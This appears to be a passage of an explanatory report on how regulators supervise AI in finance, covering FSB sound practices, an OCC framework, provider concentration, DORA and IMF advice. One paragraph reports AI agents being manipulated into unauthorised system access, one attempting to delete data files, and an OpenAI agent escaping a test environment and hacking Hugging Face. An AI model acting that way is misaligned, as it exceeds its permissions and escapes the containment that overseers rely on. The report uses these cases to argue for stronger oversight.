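The FSB's draft sound practices are voluntary, and smaller firms may adapt them (DIGIT, *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services*, 2026). The law firm Skadden still expects them to influence supervisors (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). The FSB didn't design the draft for the risks of frontier models, the most capable ones, but Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB thinks some of the practices would help.

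The FSB covers human oversight much more fully than the IMF note does. Its draft distinguishes several forms, including a person who approves every decision, a person who steps in only when needed, and a switch that stops the system. Overseers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Firms should also investigate when staff consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them, which is the problem in the example of the clerk and the 160 refunds.

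For agents that handle money, the draft suggests human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, no direct access to payment systems, and a record of every transaction. Each firm would choose that value. The bank in the example might let its assistant pay refunds of up to 50 euros and send larger ones to a clerk. But a value limit alone wouldn't stop a fault that paid 40 euros each to thousands of people who were owed nothing, so the bank would also want to limit the daily total.

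The final version is stricter on this point. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The FSB also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

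Some evidence supports this concern. DIGIT describes a case study from the final report in which testers at a large life insurer found they could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. The Express Tribune reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Read strictly, the IMF note reserves all decisions for people. The FSB accepts that agents will act and asks firms to specify when an agent must stop and ask a person. This is easier to apply to a bank that handles thousands of small refunds, but it depends heavily on choosing the right triggers in advance.

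### The US framework for examiners

In November 2026, the OCC issued its bank examiners a framework that covers generative AI and agents. The framework calls the technology "Super Intelligence", an official renaming that follows an executive order of 2 October 2026. The term here covers everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, including ordinary bank chatbots, along with the technology's expected progress, although it usually means machines far more capable than people.

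Examiners may rank a use by the possible consequences of failure, the authority the bank has given the system and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less. A simple rule-following agent that can start payments could therefore rank above an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The refund assistant would rise in the ranking at each stage even if the bank never changed the model.

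The OCC's framework gives examiners a method that uses the IMF note's contrast between analysis and execution. Like the FSB, the OCC allows systems that act and expects tighter controls when more is at stake. But it says only that controls "could" increase with the consequences, and it doesn't require banks to set a separate risk appetite for the technology. The OCC also used AI to help prepare the framework, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text, which is the division of labour the IMF note recommends.

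### Premises that no longer hold

Shabsigh and Boukherouaa thought that planting false material online might not yet be a serious risk, because models at the time relied on text from before 2021. They warned that this could change quickly. Microsoft's Bing chatbot was already searching the web in early 2023, and many systems now do so while they answer, so a misleading page can affect a reply on the day somebody publishes it. This makes their warning about manipulation more urgent than they believed.

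The claim that generative AI produces text rather than decisions is more seriously outdated, because it was their main argument for the central rule. When a language model controls an agent, the text it generates can be the instruction that sends a payment. The rule now needs a different justification, such as that someone must answer for mistakes or that money is hard to recover. Those reasons apply more strongly to a large loan than to a 40-euro refund, so they favour supervision in proportion to risk over a flat ban on automated decisions.

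The note's appendix also has a table of language models with several errors. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size.)

| Model | What the note's table has | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Made by Google AI | Microsoft and Nvidia made it |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | Made by Google AI; 1.75 trillion parameters; June 2022 | AI21 Labs released it in August 2021 with 178 billion |
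| Blender | Made by the Blender Institute, Netherlands | Facebook, now Meta, made it; the institute produces animated films |
| WuDao 2.0 | June 2022 | June 2021 |
| GPT-3 | November 2022 | June 2020; ChatGPT came out in November 2022 |
| GPT-4 | 175 billion parameters | OpenAI had not disclosed the number |

The table lists Google as the developer of two models that other companies built. None of the recommendations depends on these rows, but a bank that used the table to work out which companies it relied on would be misled.

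## Building supervisory capacity and overseeing outside AI providers

A supervisor who reviews banks one at a time can easily miss that several of them bought their credit model from the same company. To notice this, authorities need staff who understand the technology and a record of which companies supply which banks. Both IMF papers recommend building this capacity. They list the tasks in no particular order, but completing each one makes the next easier.

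### From hiring to sharing

Boukherouaa and colleagues suggested that supervisors add AI specialists and data scientists to their staff, mainly so the authorities could use AI themselves. The Bank of Thailand, for instance, used AI to check the minutes of banks' board meetings for compliance, and the Dutch central bank used machine learning to look for networks of suspicious transactions. Staff with the skills to build such tools can also question banks about their models.

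Supervisors next need to find out which AI models firms are using. A useful record would list each model, the decision it affects, its supplier and what the firm would do if the model stopped working. It should also cover the supplier's own suppliers, because a small software company may be reselling a large company's model.

To monitor AI use, supervisors need to repeat their surveys at intervals. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey that the Bank and the FCA have run on the subject. In Japan, a central bank survey found that more than 90 percent of financial institutions use generative AI, according to Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan's financial institutions use GenAI* (2026), and most respondents called it usable but in need of improvement. That figure measures how many institutions use the technology, but not how much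 they rely on it. A bank whose staff summarise documents with a chatbot counts the same as one that uses AI to approve loans. The FSB reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI, partly because they lacked shared definitions and comparable data.

Supervisors also have to talk to developers, because banks often can't answer their questions. In the 2024 British survey, 46 percent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had built it.

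These conversations should reveal gaps in the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between companies a financial regulator may supervise and those it may not. Boukherouaa and colleagues warned that providers outside the perimeter often lead technological advances. For example, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in May 2025 that the supervisor of American credit unions still had no power to examine the technology companies that credit unions rely on. The office had asked Congress in 2015 to grant that power.

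The last task is to share the results with supervisors abroad. A provider may sell the same model in many countries, and the first supervisor to find a fault in it should be able to warn the others.

### How short of skills supervisors are

Officials in several regions say they are short of skilled staff, but the evidence is limited. S&P Global interviewed senior officials at six supervisory authorities and one international institution between December 2025 and March 2026, and reported talent shortages and problems with data and infrastructure. SEACEN (2026), a training and research centre for Asian central banks, surveyed 33 central banks and monetary authorities, and 13 of its 19 full members replied. It lists the availability of skilled staff among the challenges of bringing AI into central banking.

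*AI governance and implementation* (Tissot and Sirello, 2025) describes a larger survey covering 60 jurisdictions. Central banks were actively experimenting with generative AI, but BIS researchers noted that many were still in the first phase of adoption. NDTV reported on a group of ten central banks, most of which did not treat AI as a core part of their operations.

These surveys mostly cover central banks' own use of AI. Some central banks don't supervise financial firms, and a bank supervisor could be slow to adopt AI yet good at examining it. A better measure of supervisory capacity would be the number of specialists an authority has for each bank it oversees, and how long its vacancies stay open. Until someone collects that data, the case for hiring rests on surveys of a few dozen institutions and on common sense.

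### National strategies and poorer countries

Boukherouaa and colleagues recommended national AI strategies, which can do some things that a bank supervisor can't, such as increase the supply of people with AI skills. They observed that large companies hire these people away and that universities produce too few graduates to replace them. A supervisor can raise its salaries to compete for those graduates, but only a government can pay for more university places.

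They also claimed that AI in finance had "proven to be most effective" in countries whose strategies involve all the relevant public and private bodies. Their annex doesn't establish this. It counts more than 600 policy initiatives and describes common themes, but they say in it that they offer no view on the strategies' quality. Countries with a strategy may already have had more money and stronger banks.

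The 2021 paper briefly mentions consumer education twice but doesn't say what to teach. A programme could teach borrowers to ask why they were refused a loan, or to recognise a faked video of their bank's chief executive. It would do little about the risks of a shared model, because customers can't see the model.

Boukherouaa and colleagues thought AI could make credit cheaper in poorer countries, especially where no registry records people's past borrowing. But these countries lacked investment, access to research and trained people. Many languages also have too little text online to train good language models, so chatbots may serve customers worse in those languages. The authors asked international organisations to transfer knowledge and raise investment, and wanted more poor countries admitted to the intergovernmental groups on AI.

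The IMF is still worried about this gap. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) reported in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that participants at a December 2025 workshop saw governments' capacity as a binding constraint on a stable transition. Security World Market, a trade publication, reported the IMF's concern that attackers may target regions with weaker defences.

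### How one flaw could spread

In the 2021 paper, the systemic risk begins when a few companies come to supply most AI models. Lenders that share a supplier end up with similar models and make similar decisions, so when those decisions are wrong, the losses arrive together and spread quickly. Tobias Adrian, who still heads the IMF's Monetary and Capital Markets Department, makes the same point in *AI Is Transforming Finance. Can We Keep the Financial System Safe?* (International Banker, 2026), where he argues that each firm can look well managed while the system grows fragile.

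The evidence for the first step is good, at least in computing. In the 2024 British survey, the three most common providers in each category accounted for 73 percent of firms' mentions of cloud providers, 44 percent for model providers and 33 percent for data providers. These shares don't measure how much lending depended on each company. In October 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud business interrupted services at both Lloyds Bank and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase on the same day.

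The second step is less certain. Two banks can buy the same software and train it on their own borrowers, which gives them different models. But models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. So switching supplier may give a bank less diversity than it expects.

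The nearest evidence for the third step comes from investment funds. In August 2007, many funds that traded on similar statistical signals lost heavily within a few days. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo studied the episode and thought that one large fund had probably started selling, which moved prices against the others. Modern AI played no part, but the mechanism is the one the IMF authors fear. It is still uncertain whether it would work the same way in lending, where decisions take longer and lenders can't see their rivals' loan books.

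The IMF's October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* found that exchange-traded funds run by AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed equity funds took more than a year. Boukherouaa and colleagues described a feedback loop in credit. When defaults fall, banks lend more, which can push defaults down further, and the same loop works in reverse in a downturn. They thought AI could speed up this loop and make it harder to see, which is plausible, but they had no measurements.

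### Herding, rumours and bank runs

Shabsigh and Boukherouaa also described dangers specific to generative AI. If analysts at many banks ask a chatbot about a booming market, and the chatbot has learned from enthusiastic public commentary, they may all receive the same enthusiastic report. AI investment advisers could all tell their clients to sell at the same time. A false story about a bank, invented by a chatbot or planted by an attacker, could start a run.

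An experiment gives some reason to doubt the herding claim. In 2025 Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, had language models play a classic trading game in which each player has private information and can also see what others did. The models relied more on their own information and herded less than human players had, though they did herd when the researchers steered them towards maximising profit. Because the game gives each player different information, it doesn't test what happens when the same model gives everyone the same starting view, which was the concern in the IMF note.

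Bank runs can move fast. Depositors withdrew 42 billion dollars from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day in March 2023, as alarm spread on social media. Two British organisations, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper, later showed AI-generated rumours about a bank to 500 customers. A third said they were extremely likely to move their money, and another 27 percent said they were somewhat likely. People often don't do what they say they would in surveys, so this is weak evidence of how large the danger is, but it does suggest that a forged story could be convincing enough to matter.

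### An invented example with ten lenders

Suppose ten lenders each have 1 billion euros in loans. Six buy their credit model from provider A, three from B and one from C. A common measure of concentration is the sum of the squared market shares:

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

With ten providers serving one lender each, the index would be 0.10.

A flaw in A's model now affects 60 percent of lending, even though the model passed each lender's own review. All six lenders may have tested it on similar loans from the same calm years, so their six reviews provide little more assurance than one. If each lender loses 2 percent of its loans because of the flaw, together they lose 120 million euros at about the same time. If the model wrongly rejects a good borrower, six out of ten lenders will turn that borrower down.

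Concentration raises the chance of a large joint failure here without changing the average loss. If each provider's model has a 10 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw, independently of the others, the expected number of affected lenders is one, whether there are three providers or ten. With three providers, there is a 10 percent chance that flaws affect at least six lenders at once. With ten, the chance is about 1 in 7,000. A supervisor who examines only one lender sees the same 10 percent risk in both cases.

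The index is only as accurate as the records used to calculate it. If B had secretly built its product on A's model, the index calculated from the contracts would still be 0.46, but the true figure would be 0.82.

### Who can inspect the provider

The IMF papers offer only a partial remedy. Boukherouaa and colleagues would require providers and users to have defences against AI-specific attacks. These would help if an attacker had caused the flaw in A's model, but not if A had made a mistake. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa warned that a provider could become too big to fail, but neither paper proposes that an authority designate critical providers and supervise them directly.

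The three US federal bank regulators said in guidance from June 2023 that a bank remains responsible for what it outsources. The guidance covers each stage of a contract, from planning and supplier checks to monitoring and ending the relationship. Under this approach, the six lenders in the example would each investigate A and might all miss the same flaw. The guidance creates no list of critical providers, but a separate law, the Bank Service Company Act, lets the regulators examine some services that outside companies perform for banks.

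The FSB's third-party toolkit of December 2023 gives authorities ways to identify providers on which the whole financial system depends and to share information about them. The toolkit is voluntary, and the FSB can't inspect anyone.

The EU went further with its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Financial firms must keep a register of their technology contracts, and the European authorities use these registers to help decide which providers are critical. A lead overseer can demand documents from a critical provider, inspect it and recommend changes. The overseer can fine a provider that refuses to cooperate, but it can't force one to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can tell banks to stop using the service.

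In November 2025 the authorities designated the first 19 providers. The list includes IBM, Oracle and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which sell AI services. It doesn't include the specialist AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. When a bank uses their models through a designated cloud company, the authorities therefore oversee the cloud company but haven't designated the developer.

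Britain has a similar regime for critical third parties, with rules in force since January 2025. The Treasury designates the companies, and the financial regulators can then gather information, set requirements and give directions. A year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had not designated any companies, and a parliamentary committee urged it to name the major AI and cloud providers.

Even oversight under DORA might miss the flaw in the example, because it concentrates on whether a service is secure and keeps running, and A's model could run perfectly while misjudging borrowers. The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing this flaw because, from December 2027, it will place duties on companies that provide credit-scoring systems as well as on the lenders that use them.

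Direct oversight also has drawbacks. Participants in the IMF workshop that Barhoumi and colleagues described warned that complicated rules can favour dominant firms, which can most easily afford to comply. Banks might also treat designation as an endorsement and move more business to the designated companies, which would increase the concentration that the regime is meant to control.

### What cooperation has produced

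Both IMF papers asked countries to work together. By 2026, international work included the FSB's sound practices and a supervisory toolkit for AI, published that May by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate stock and bond markets. IOSCO had reported in March 2025 that dependence on outside providers was among the risks that regulators and firms cited most often. In January 2026, EU and British authorities signed an agreement to cooperate on overseeing critical providers, which matters because the same few cloud companies serve both markets.

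Most of this output is shared methods and voluntary practices. Supervisors in small countries can use a toolkit to work out what to ask a provider, but it gives them no power to require an answer. The agreement between the EU and Britain is more practical, though it only helps authorities that already have legal powers.

### What the IMF advises now

Since Boukherouaa's two papers, the IMF has moved towards recommending oversight of AI providers. In its October 2024 stability report, it asked regulators to have firms map their dependence on shared data, models and technology, and called for a coordinated approach to critical AI providers. In April 2026, Barhoumi and colleagues called for extending oversight of systemic risk to outside vendors and collecting better data on how financial firms use AI.

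In July 2026 the press reported an IMF warning that central banks had fallen behind on AI. Central Banking's *Central banks’ AI policies must ‘catch up’ with times* traces it to a blog post of 23 July by Adrian (2026), in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*. His advice on providers is much more concrete than anything in the 2021 or 2023 paper:

- map AI dependencies across the whole financial system
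- set minimum resilience standards for key providers
- plan for outages that hit many firms at once
- avoid policies that steer firms towards a small set of approved providers.

The first of these would reveal provider A's 60 percent share. The second and fourth may conflict, since only the largest companies might be able to meet a demanding standard. Adrian acknowledged that authorities have to balance the benefits of known suppliers against the danger of too much concentration.

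He also wanted stress tests to capture how fast AI systems act and how they interact. He suggested that authorities short of expertise use specialised outside institutions to assess complex systems. That may be the quickest option for a small country, though its authority would still need someone on staff who can judge the assessor's work. Like Boukherouaa and colleagues, he thought AI should support supervisors' judgement without replacing it.

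Cybersecurity has become a bigger part of the advice. In June 2026, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* that AI is speeding up the discovery of software vulnerabilities and potentially their exploitation. Rangachary Ravikumar worked on both this paper and the 2021 one.

The latest advice warns that AI companies might run into financial trouble, a danger that neither of Boukherouaa's papers covered. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, examined 14 deals since 2023 in which AI firms financed one another. The deals involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, against promises of $1.4 trillion in later revenue. They warned that stress at one company could reduce the expected revenue of the others and weaken the debt behind the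 deals. A bank could then lose money on AI investments just as its AI supplier was struggling to stay in business.
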